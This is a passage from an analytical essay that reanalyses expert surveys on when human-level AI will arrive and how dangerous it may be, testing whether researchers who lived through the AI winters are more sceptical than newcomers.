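Müller and Bostrom published the "never" answers only for all four groups together. If all seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% question were among the 29 most cited authors, they would make up 24% of that group, almost the same share as among the Fellows. That seems unlikely, because then nobody at a philosophy conference with Dreyfus as a keynote speaker would have ticked it. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised answers online, so anyone with the file could count the "never" answers by group.

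Answers to Müller and Bostrom's first question show how unstable these shares are. Asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, about 30 people (17.8%) chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". At most seven of them can have ticked "never" for the 50% question, so at least 23 either left that question blank or gave a year by which HLMI would have an even chance of existing, despite having just said that no method would contribute to it. Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups on this option, which is the closest they came to publishing a comparison of outright disbelief.

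Two differences in wording probably raised Etzioni's figure. He asked about superintelligence, a much higher bar than a machine as good as a typical worker. Half of the most cited authors saw at most a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom also told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which Etzioni did not.

Neither of the later surveys shows whether the Fellows were more sceptical than other AI researchers. Walsh plotted the "never" answers from his survey on a graph but printed no percentages, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* does not report what share of respondents answered "never".

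### Eminence, research area or the question itself

If the Fellows really were 10 or 20 percentage points more likely to say "never" than other AI researchers, eminence is a poor explanation on this evidence. The most cited authors gave about the same answers as the Greek researchers. They also expected the milestone sooner than the ordinary AI authors in Walsh's survey, who answered the same question about the same milestone. The most cited authors' even-chance date was 37 years away when they answered, compared with 44 years for Walsh's authors. The list of most cited authors probably included many veterans, since it counted citations from all years and dates from 2013, before most of the boom in deep learning. Neither seniority nor citations predicted people's timelines in the 2016 ESPAI either.

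Research area is a better-supported explanation, at least for AGI researchers. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, uses public predictions of human-level AI collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. It puts the median prediction since 2000 at 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) considered whether AGI researchers were overoptimistic about their own projects, knew something others didn't, or had chosen the field because they already expected success. She found that the data fitted all three explanations, but she found it hard to imagine that the last played no part. A similar effect could have made the Fellows more sceptical, since many had built careers on planning or logic and may have chosen those subjects partly because general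 intelligence seemed out of reach.

The differences look smaller outside AGI research. Walsh's AI and robotics experts gave dates four years apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares those dates with 2057, the machine learning authors' median answer to the most similar question, and concludes that experts in different areas roughly agree. The paper calls Walsh's question almost identical to the ESPAI's, but his HLMI only had to match typical workers in most professions. The machine learning authors gave a slightly earlier date for a much harder milestone, which suggests that they were somewhat less sceptical than the wider AI community from which AAAI picks its Fellows.

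Where people trained may matter more than either. In the ESPAI, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. AAAI began as an American association, and its Fellows in 2016 were probably much more American than the people publishing at a machine learning conference. Part of any extra doubt among the Fellows could therefore be shared by Americans of every age.

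The wording of the question could account for the whole gap. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% of respondents answered "never" when the question specified a 50% probability, and 16.5% did when it specified 90%. In the ESPAI, a change of wording moved the median date by 50 years. Seniority could still have contributed, but testing that would have required asking ordinary AI researchers Etzioni's exact question in 2016, and none of these surveys did.

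## What did researchers predict during and soon after the AI winters?

The surveys of 2012 to 2017 came about twenty years or more after the second AI winter ended, when researchers had many other reasons for doubt. Forecasts from nearer the winters would be better evidence, especially one set from before the first winter and another from after the second. One such pair exists, from 1972 and 2006. Doubt appears to double between them, but much of the increase may come from the wording of a single question.

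### The 1972 poll

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the earliest known poll of experts on human-level AI. Donald Michie directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, and his article in Nature declared the young subject "here to stay". The poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated how many years it would take to build computers with intelligence at adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom print lower percentages, but theirs add up to only 62 and look like numbers of people.)

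These researchers expressed their doubts in 1972, before the first AI winter is usually said to have begun, so the winter can't have caused those doubts. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that their median estimate of fifty years was longer than in almost all later surveys, which mostly gave thirty to forty. They seem to have had only five options, so some who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

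Earlier disappointments might have influenced Michie's respondents, who had seen at least one big promise fail. In 1966 an advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for such work.

They also answered a question about danger, which was unusual for a poll at the time. About half of those who replied called the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines negligible. Most of the others called it substantial and a few called it overwhelming, although most of the group didn't expect such machines within 20 years. They were about to live through the first winter, but nobody seems to have asked them this question again, so we can't tell whether the winters changed their minds.

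Some leading researchers were discussing the same risk in private. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, used archives to reconstruct a meeting on Lake Como in June 1972, where Michie, John McCarthy and eight others considered threats to humanity from machines as intelligent as people. Their worries included political megalomaniacs using such machines, but they decided to put off any action until the technology was more advanced. Powell argues that their claim that it was "too early" to speculate was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. If she is right, researchers of that period who called the dangers remote may have done so partly to protect their funding.

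### Thirty years with almost no forecasts

Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005, leaving a gap that covers both winters. Individual forecasts are nearly as rare. The collection he examined has only three between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they calculated when computers would match the estimated computing power of the human brain, which has little to do with the mood of the field.

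Muehlhauser thinks the failure of the early optimism made experts quieter about timelines, and he may well be right. But their silence is weak evidence of doubt. Most early AI papers didn't mention timelines either, and someone who expects AI in a hundred years has little reason to publish the date, whether or not there is an AI winter.

A few recollections describe people changing their minds. Danny Hillis arrived at MIT as a freshman in 1974, in what should have been the first winter, and found AI in "explosive growth". When he joined its AI laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems were "looking more difficult", because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks. Hillis was a newcomer, and he learned this from the research rather than from the loss of funding.

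In 1982, after funding had recovered, Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune that AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce. He feared that the new boom would end in disappointment, as the last one had. His account and Powell's suggest that worries about funding could lead researchers either to make bold promises in public or to reassure people that the dangers were far off.

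### The audience at Dartmouth in 2006

The AI@50 conference in July 2006 marked fifty years since the Dartmouth summer project that launched the field. The audience used wireless voting devices to answer 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. The organisers didn't publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained them and published three of them. The table shows two of these alongside Michie's poll.

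| Answer | 1972: adult human level | 2006: every aspect of human intelligence | 2006: understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years (1972) or 25 years (2006) | 27% | 7% | 25% |
| After that, but within 50 years | 32% | 11% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 42% | 41% | 40% |
| Never | Apparently not an option | 41% | 14% |

In 1972, 42% expected to wait more than fifty years. In 2006, 81% expected that or answered "never" when asked about simulating "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The increase is consistent with lasting doubt from the winters, but only 54% of the same 2006 audience gave one of those answers when asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

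The "never" answers are especially unreliable. Fifty of the 123 people who answered the question about every aspect of intelligence said "never", compared with 15 of the 110 who answered the question about the brain's architecture. Unless the group of voters changed a good deal between the two questions, at least 22 people said machines would never simulate human intelligence but gave a date for understanding the brain well enough to build a simulation of human thought. Some may have thought people would have the knowledge but never use it. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* records a simpler explanation from Muehlhauser, that the phrase "every other aspect" may have made people think of consciousness.

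He also suspects that many of the voters were students. DARPA had paid for several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students to attend, alongside prominent researchers and the surviving members of the 1956 project. No published figures separate the veterans' votes from the students', so we can't learn what winter-era researchers thought even from the 41%.

Five people from the 1956 project spoke at the conference, and their views differed even though they had all been around for both winters. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would still fall short of it by then, and Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff said that really smart machines were not far off and that the danger was political. Marvin Minsky gave no date and complained that too few students were pursuing their own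 ideas.

### Hanson's question to veterans

From 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, asked people with about twenty years' experience how far their subfield had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. The question didn't require anyone to name a date. *AI Progress Estimate* describes the results. Hanson wanted respondents to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, since otherwise they might pick areas that looked important only because they had gone well.

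Most answers were low. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which look for solutions that obey a set of rules, had already passed human level twenty years earlier.

Hanson then extrapolated. If a subfield covers 10% of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same rate:

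20 ÷ 10% = 200 years for the whole distance

200 − 20 = 180 years still to go

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same method to all his answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392.

The people he asked in 2012 had started in the field by about 1992, so they fit the winter-era cohort almost exactly. But there were only about 15 respondents, whom he had mostly met at conferences and private events, and he asked no newcomers for comparison (ESPAI later asked people at all career stages a version of the question). They also gave him percentages rather than forecasts, and someone who says a field has come 5% of the way can still expect the rest to go quickly.

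Nobody Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed progress speeding up. From 2014 onwards, four people had, and three of them dated the change to the previous two to five years, though two others thought their fields were slowing down. Assuming a constant rate leaves out such changes. At Cardie's rate, for example, language processing would have needed another 80 years from 2013, but language models were ahead of that schedule within about ten years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026, the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s.

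### Do older people predict later dates?

The most direct early test of whether age affects AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It took 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 from a collection of public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned, and reduced each to a single date for human-level AI. It used these dates to test the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before their own deaths. The idea began with Pattie Maes of MIT, who compared people's forecasts for uploading minds into computers with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the dates matched, but nobody kept the data.

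This law implies that older people should have shorter timelines, which is the opposite of the generational claim. If everyone expects to live to 80 and hopes to be saved by AI, a 30-year-old will put it 50 years away and a 70-year-old only 10. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that, in a cleaned version with 65 predictions, the correlation between age and predicted years to AI was −0.017, where 0 means no relationship. Older people predicted neither earlier nor later dates than younger people.

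This is weak evidence against the generational claim. Even if AI Impacts had ages for all 65, a sample that small couldn't rule out a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction. Wishful thinking among older people could also have offset their doubts. And because the data covers six decades, age is a poor proxy for experience of the winters. A 60-year-old forecasting in 1965 had seen no winter, while a 60-year-old AI researcher in 2010 had probably seen one.

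Armstrong and Sotala also compared experts with non-experts, but their comparison contained an error. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, and concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction *rested on* expert authority, so Moravec, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared as both expert and non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

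Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the person's field. Among AI researchers outside AGI, 27% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years away and 23% were for more than 75 years away. Among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, the figures were 13% and 50%. The samples are tiny, but experts no longer look the same as outsiders; they look less doubtful. Knowing the field therefore doesn't by itself seem to make people sceptical. Armstrong didn't divide the researchers by length of career.

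### Who ends up in the collection

The bigger problem is that these people chose to make predictions in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why such people would have shorter timelines than their colleagues. Those who expect AI soon are more worried or excited about it, and publishers prefer surprising claims. The original collection included Ray Kurzweil's side of a bet, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not Mitchell Kapor's, that none would. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and estimated that the public ones were earlier by somewhat less than a decade.

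The bias could be worse for veterans. If researchers learned from the winters not to make public forecasts, the people most affected are missing from the collection, and the correlation with age doesn't describe them. The collection includes few career researchers anyway. By Muehlhauser's count, 41 of the 65 predictions came from a close-knit group of futurists or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

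The same bias may exaggerate how optimistic the field was before the winters. All six pre-1980 predictions in the cleaned collection put AI less than 30 years away, yet the median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years. Part of the supposed change from early optimism to later doubt may come from comparing the boldest people of the 1960s with ordinary researchers from later years.

### The same people, years later

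Nobody asked the same researchers before and after an AI winter, which would have settled much of this question. Michie reported only totals, the Dartmouth voters were different people, and Hanson asked each person about the past just once. The remaining evidence comes from a few people who spoke on the subject more than once.

Good had already pushed back his forecast before the first winter. McCarthy's view seems to have hardly changed. In May 1973, as the first winter approached, he wrote in a memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, that machines would ultimately be capable of any intellectual task humans can do. He still thought so in 1977, when he said that building them needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and in 2006 he still thought human-level AI was likely.

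Hanson did change his mind. He told The Blaze that in 1983, when he was a 25-year-old physics student, reading about AI demonstrations convinced him that machines would soon outthink people, so he quit his course and moved to Silicon Valley to work on AI. He now thinks similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150. "I've learned my lesson," he said. But he left AI research in 1993, so a survey of working AI researchers after that would have missed him.

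## Does seniority predict answers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI?

Robin Hanson is also missing from the ESPAI, because AI Impacts invites only people who have recently published at leading AI venues. But for researchers who stayed in the field, the survey is the largest direct test of the generational claim. In 2023, length of career had no detectable effect on timelines, but it may have had some effect on views about danger. Researchers with at least 20 years in their field were about ten percentage points less likely than respondents overall to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. However, nobody has published the size of that group, and many of its members probably entered AI after the second AI winter.

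### Who took part

In summer 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 replied. In October 2023 it tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its report on the 2024 round, summed up respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so forecasts seem to have moved earlier again.

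Two of the venues added in 2023, AAAI and IJCAI, cover the whole of AI, which brought the survey closer to the community from which AAAI picks its Fellows. This made almost no difference to timelines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with people who had published only at the other four venues. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were about three months apart. The second group also included many machine learning specialists, so this isn't a clean comparison of research areas, but it doesn't support the idea that the wider AI community is much more sceptical.

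The survey invites only researchers who published a paper in the previous year, so it misses those who have retired and those who lost faith in AI and left the field. Even a perfect breakdown by age would therefore compare newcomers with the veterans who stayed, who may be more hopeful than those who left.

Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity, dividing 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. This helps test the generational claim, because a veteran who thinks HLMI will never arrive has to set that doubt aside to judge the danger. Later in the survey, each person also answered one of several questions about human extinction.

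AI Impacts randomly gave most respondents a timeline question about HLMI and the rest one about the full automation of jobs. This let it ask more questions without making the survey longer, but left smaller groups to compare by seniority.

Grace and colleagues used three measures of seniority in 2023: citations, the year someone started a doctorate, and years in their current field. They looked up citations and doctorate dates in public sources for a random sample of 369 respondents, mainly to compare them with people who hadn't replied. The figures for years in the field probably come from respondents' answers to a question about the AI area they had worked in longest. Grace and colleagues published no similar breakdown for 2022.

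### Timelines by length of career

Grace and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups by time in the field, and separately into four by citations, then plotted each group's average forecast for HLMI. They found no significant effect of either measure. The 2016 round also found no significant effect, but half of its respondents had careers of six years or less.

The 2023 groups were small. The four groups based on time in the field had 65, 36, 48 and 59 people, 208 in total, although 1,714 people had answered the HLMI question. The groups based on citations each had between 53 and 63 people. Grace and colleagues didn't report the size of any difference or an interval around it, so readers can't tell directly how large a difference the survey could have missed.

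Their comparison of 2022 with 2023 allows a rough estimate. Among people who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, the average fell by 12.5 years, with an interval from 7.6 to 17.4, or about 5 years either way. About 1,100 people contributed to that result, if half of the 2022 respondents got this version of the question. If forecasts vary about as much within the seniority groups, then comparing the 65 newest researchers with the 59 longest-serving would give:

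5 × √(1/65 + 1/59) ÷ √(1/230 + 1/875) ≈ 12 years either way

So the survey could easily have missed a ten-year gap between the forecasts of the newest and longest-serving researchers, but probably not a gap of several decades. If the AI winters had led veterans to expect HLMI in the next century while newcomers expected it in the 2040s, the difference should have been visible even in groups this small.

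### Danger by length of career

Grace and colleagues wrote that seniority had "little effect" on the chance respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. They based this on the share of each group that gave those outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has the same figures. The last column here is calculated from those figures.

| Group in 2023 | Gave "extremely bad" at least 5% | Difference from all participants, in points |
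|---|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% | |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% | +4.5 |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% | +1.2 |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% | −1.5 |
| Started doctorate by 2018 | 58.8% | +1.0 |
| Started doctorate by 2013 | 58.5% | +0.7 |
| Started doctorate by 2003 | 54.7% | −3.1 |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% | −3.4 |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% | −6.4 |
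| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% | −9.8 |

"Little effect" fairly describes the rows on citations and doctorates. It's harder to defend for years in the field, where concern falls with each step up in experience, as the generational claim predicts.

The table also makes this gap look smaller than it probably is, because the groups overlap. Someone with 25 years in the field appears in all three of the last rows and among all participants as well. The newest researchers have no row of their own, but we can estimate one. Respondents had worked in their main area for a median of five years, so about half belong in the "5 or more years" row. If that half averages 54.4% and everyone together averages 57.8%, the newer half must be at about:

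2 × 57.8% − 54.4% = 61.2%

On this estimate, 61% of researchers with less than five years in their field gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with 20 years or more. The estimate assumes that respondents whose time in the field is known are typical of all respondents, which may not be true.

The gap could be sampling error if few respondents had 20 years or more. Grace and colleagues didn't report how many did, or test the difference. The table below shows how far sampling error alone could move the 48% figure for different group sizes.

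| People with 20+ years in their field | 95% interval around 48% |
|---|---|
| 25 | 28% to 68% |
| 50 | 34% to 62% |
| 100 | 38% to 58% |
| 200 | 41% to 55% |

If the group had fewer than about 100 people, the interval includes the figure for all participants, and the group was very likely smaller than that. In the timeline analysis, time in the field was known for only 208 of 1,714 people (12%). The same share of the 2,704 people who answered the question about outcomes would be about 330, and with a median of five years, few of them can have had 20 years in the field. The steady fall across the three rows is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each row contains the people in the next one, so a few unworried veterans would lower all three figures.

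The other two measures of seniority give weaker support. Researchers who started a doctorate by 2003 were only 3 points below the overall figure. Concern didn't rise or fall consistently with citations. People with at least 100 citations were more worried than respondents overall, so those with fewer than 100 were presumably less worried, and concern fell again among the most cited. Citations are a poor guide to who worked through the AI winters, but they are a better guide to eminence. If eminence made researchers dismissive of danger, people with over 10,000 citations should have been well below everyone else, but they were only 1.5 points below.

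The 5% threshold also treats someone who gives extinction-like outcomes a 5% chance the same as someone who gives them 60%. Since 5% was the median answer, many people probably answered exactly 5%, and slightly different rounding could have put them below the threshold. Veterans and newcomers could differ much more, or much less, in how often they give 20% or 30%.

Grace and colleagues wanted to know whether the headline results were distorted because highly cited authors were less likely to take part. A 10-point gap in a small group would hardly move an average over 2,700 people, so the effect was small for their purpose, even though 10 points would be a substantial disagreement between generations.

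Even if the whole gap is real, it doesn't mean the longest-serving researchers dismiss AI risk. Nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A newspaper could accurately report either that figure or that veterans are less worried than their younger colleagues, but the two reports would give readers opposite impressions.

### Larger differences than seniority

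Several other things shifted the 2023 timelines by amounts that the survey could measure clearly:

| Comparison | Even-chance forecasts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about all tasks or about all occupations | 2047 or 2116 | 69 years |
| Asked for years or for probabilities | 17 or 34 years away | 17 years |
| Asked in 2023 or in 2022 | 2047 or 2060 | 13 years |
| Undergraduate study in Asia or elsewhere | Earlier for Asia | 11 years |

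The second row compares the two question formats that AI Impacts had also used in 2016. This time, 875 people estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other 837 estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The second group's date for an even chance was twice as far away, even though AI Impacts again assigned the formats at random.

This makes it hard to say what any researcher's timeline is. A senior researcher who would answer "17 years" to one version of the question might well give answers that imply 34 years in the other. Changing the format alone can produce a larger gap than seniority is likely to.

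ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the average forecast moved 13 years in little more than a year, after hardly changing in the previous six. If researchers' timelines mostly reflected lessons learned decades earlier, they shouldn't have moved so quickly. Checking whether veterans' forecasts moved as far as everyone else's would require breakdowns by seniority from both years.

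The regional gap appeared in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. The 2023 comparison covered 624 people who had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. Some answers about danger also differed by region. On the direct questions about extinction, the median was 10% for people who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. But on the question with five outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can double when a fairly small share of them move from 5% to 10%.

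As with the AAAI Fellows, region could produce an apparent seniority effect if researchers with 20 years in the field are more likely than newcomers to have studied in Europe or North America.

#### Prior thought

AI Impacts also asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Its *FAQ* on methods lists the answers, from "very little" (the person couldn't remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (it had been a particular interest). On the extinction questions, people who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little.

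As Grace and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that thinking about AI risk makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about it. Veterans had certainly had longer than newcomers to think about the subject. If they had also thought about it more, that would have tended to raise their estimates, and comparing them with newcomers who had thought about it as much might reveal a larger generational gap than the published table does.

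One set of figures on prior thought can't be right as printed. According to an appendix table in the paper, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. Those two groups add up to about 1,000 people, but only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 people, gave those outcomes at least a 10% chance. That leaves at most about 30 such people among the other 970 respondents, who had presumably thought about it a moderate amount, which is not credible. The next table in the appendix also gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. Prior thought may well matter, but the 71% figure is too unreliable to quote.

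#### The wording of the extinction question

In 2023 different people saw different questions about extinction:

| What the question asked about | People | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causing the same thing | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

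Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the median answer was higher for the narrower question. People probably find it easier to take a danger seriously when the question describes how it might happen.

The shares in the last column differ by up to 10 points, about as much as the share of worried researchers differs between the longest-serving group and respondents overall. Part of the difference between questions makes sense, because the third covers only a century. A seniority gap of 10 points would be worth knowing about, but choosing one sensible question over another can change the answers by as much.

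### Progress within a career

The survey also contains a question that looks perfect for testing what veterans learned from the winters. AI Impacts asked which AI area people had worked in for longest, how long they had worked in it, and whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of that time. Most said the second half:

| Faster progress in | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
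| Second half | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| First half | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| About the same | 23% | 26% | 23% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.)

Grace and colleagues took this as a sign that AI progress had sped up over their respondents' careers. But the median respondent in 2023 had spent only five years in their area, so they were comparing about 2018 to early 2021 with early 2021 to late 2023. Neither period was close to an AI winter, so we can learn almost nothing from the overall results about researchers who have been in the field for a long time.

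For a researcher who started in 1983, the first half of their career ended in 2003 and included the whole second AI winter, while the second half included the rise of deep learning. It would be surprising if many such researchers thought progress was faster in the first half. But one might conclude from this experience that the old pessimism no longer applies, and another that fast progress has always been followed by disappointment. Answers to this question can show whether veterans noticed the acceleration, but not whether they expect it to continue.

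AI Impacts also asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, which is close to the question Hanson asked veterans. Assuming steady progress, the median ESPAI respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 372 years for Hanson's median respondent. We can't tell from the two medians how much of the difference arises because most of Hanson's answers are older, how much comes from respondents' length of experience, and how much from how they were chosen.

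Length of experience could matter even if veterans and newcomers agreed on every fact. Suppose an area stood at 0% of the way to human level in 1983, 30% in 2018 and 50% in 2023. A veteran who started in 1983 has seen half of the distance covered in 40 years:

40 ÷ 50% − 40 = 40 years still to go

A newcomer who started in 2018 has seen the area cover 20 of the 70 points that remained at the time:

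5 ÷ (20/70) − 5 = 12.5 years still to go

These two people agree about the area's history and where it stands now, and neither is more cautious by temperament. The veteran's estimate is later only because it averages in the slow decades. If researchers who worked through the AI winters do forecast this way, they might have later timelines without having learned to distrust promises. Sorting the answers to this question by years of experience would show how large the effect is and how often veterans report that progress has accelerated.

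### Looking for the winter-era cohort

The 2023 breakdown has no separate group for people who entered AI by the early 1990s. The most senior groups are researchers who started a doctorate by 2003 and those with at least 20 years in their field, who also started by 2003. Both groups include people who saw the expert systems market collapse and people who began a decade later.

Anyone could look more closely, because Grace and colleagues put the anonymised answers and the full set of questions online. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and AI Impacts invites people to use his open-source code for their own analyses in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

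The simplest approach is to select people who started in their main area by 1993, which means at least 29 years of experience in the 2022 round and 30 in the 2023 round. The analyst would then compare them with people who had less than ten years, separately for each question format and, if there were enough people, for each region. For danger, it would be worth reporting the share above several thresholds, not only 5%.

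Each person gave three points on a curve, so researchers could also use the timeline answers to distinguish sceptical veterans, whose forecasts would be later at all three points, from merely calibrated ones, whose forecasts would be more spread out. In the fixed-probabilities format, some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team recorded in 2023 as 100 million years. Counting those answers separately for veterans and newcomers would provide the closest thing yet to a comparison group for the quarter of AAAI Fellows who said superintelligence would never come.

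This method would miss veterans who changed areas. Someone who worked on expert systems from 1985 and switched to neural networks in 2005 would report 20 years or less in any one area and wouldn't count as winter-era. Researchers who switched may well be more optimistic about today's methods than those who stayed in one area for 30 years, so leaving them out could make veterans look more sceptical than they are. The year someone started a doctorate would be a better way to identify winter-era researchers.

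The bigger obstacle is the small number of veterans. Estimating the share of veterans who hold a given view to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 100 of them. If 2% of respondents entered their area by 1993 (an invented but plausible figure), the 2022 and 2023 rounds together would include about 70, enough to detect only a fairly large difference between them and other respondents. If time in the field is available for just 12% of people, as the 2023 timeline groups suggest, there would be about eight, too few to be useful. AI Impacts could get around this by looking up the doctorate dates of all 2,778 people who responded in 2023, as it has already done for 369 of them.

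## What do other surveys show about career stage?

The clearest test outside the ESPAI, from 2019, also found no sign that researchers with longer careers expect HLMI later. The other surveys provide much less evidence about views on danger. The best of them makes a large gap between senior and junior researchers unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points. Some other teams recorded their respondents' experience but compared them by employer, region or gender instead.

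### Years since graduation

In autumn 2019, two of the people behind the first ESPAI ran a similar survey with new colleagues. They contacted researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 responded. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the forecasts. The survey's bar for HLMI was lower than the ESPAI's, because machines only had to beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whatever the cost. The 289 people with usable answers gave this an even chance by 2060. When the team reanalysed the 2016 ESPAI answers with the same method, the even-chance date for that survey's harder milestone was 2058.

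The team then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic on people's forecasts while holding the others fixed. They measured seniority in two ways, by citations and by years since the first university degree, which they treated as a stand-in for age. Their fullest model gave these estimates:

| Characteristic | Effect on the wait for HLMI (log scale) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
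| More years since first degree | −0.070 | 0.087 |
| More citations | +0.084 | 0.113 |
| First degree in Asia, not North America | −0.495 | 0.230 |
| Asked for years, not probabilities | −0.570 | 0.195 |

A negative number means a shorter wait. Contrary to the generational claim, people who had graduated longer ago gave slightly earlier dates, while highly cited people gave slightly later ones. Both estimates are smaller than their standard errors, so chance could easily have produced them. Zhang and colleagues don't state the unit for years since graduation, so we can't convert that estimate into a difference per decade.

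The other two effects are larger and match what the ESPAI found about region and question format. The paper describes the format effect as 57% shorter timelines, but a coefficient of −0.57 on a log scale means a smaller reduction:

1 − e^(−0.57) ≈ 43%

Even these two results would not survive a correction for the number of characteristics the team tested.

This is better evidence than the ESPAI comparison in one respect, because the model controls for where people studied. If senior researchers only seemed doubtful because more of them came from North America, the regression should separate the effect of region from that of seniority. But the model assumes that every extra year since graduation has the same proportional effect. The respondents graduated in 2009 on average, so the estimate mostly reflects differences between people who graduated in, say, 2003 and 2013. If only those who saw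 the expert systems market collapse had become doubtful, the estimate would barely have changed.

The survey also gives some reason to think that late dates for HLMI don't come from a general distrust of promises about AI. Someone with that distrust should also give late dates for smaller milestones, such as a machine that can fold laundry or write a bestselling novel, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two sets of dates. Each person forecast only three of the smaller milestones, so the survey could have missed a modest link. People's HLMI dates also had no significant relationship with whether they expected HLMI to be good or bad for humanity.

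The median respondent gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 2% chance, down from 5% in 2016. The team compared these answers by survey year and by definition of HLMI, but not by career stage.

### The same researchers three years later

Zhang and colleagues also sent a survey using the original definition of HLMI to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. Of the 84 who replied, the team could match 49 to their earlier forecasts.

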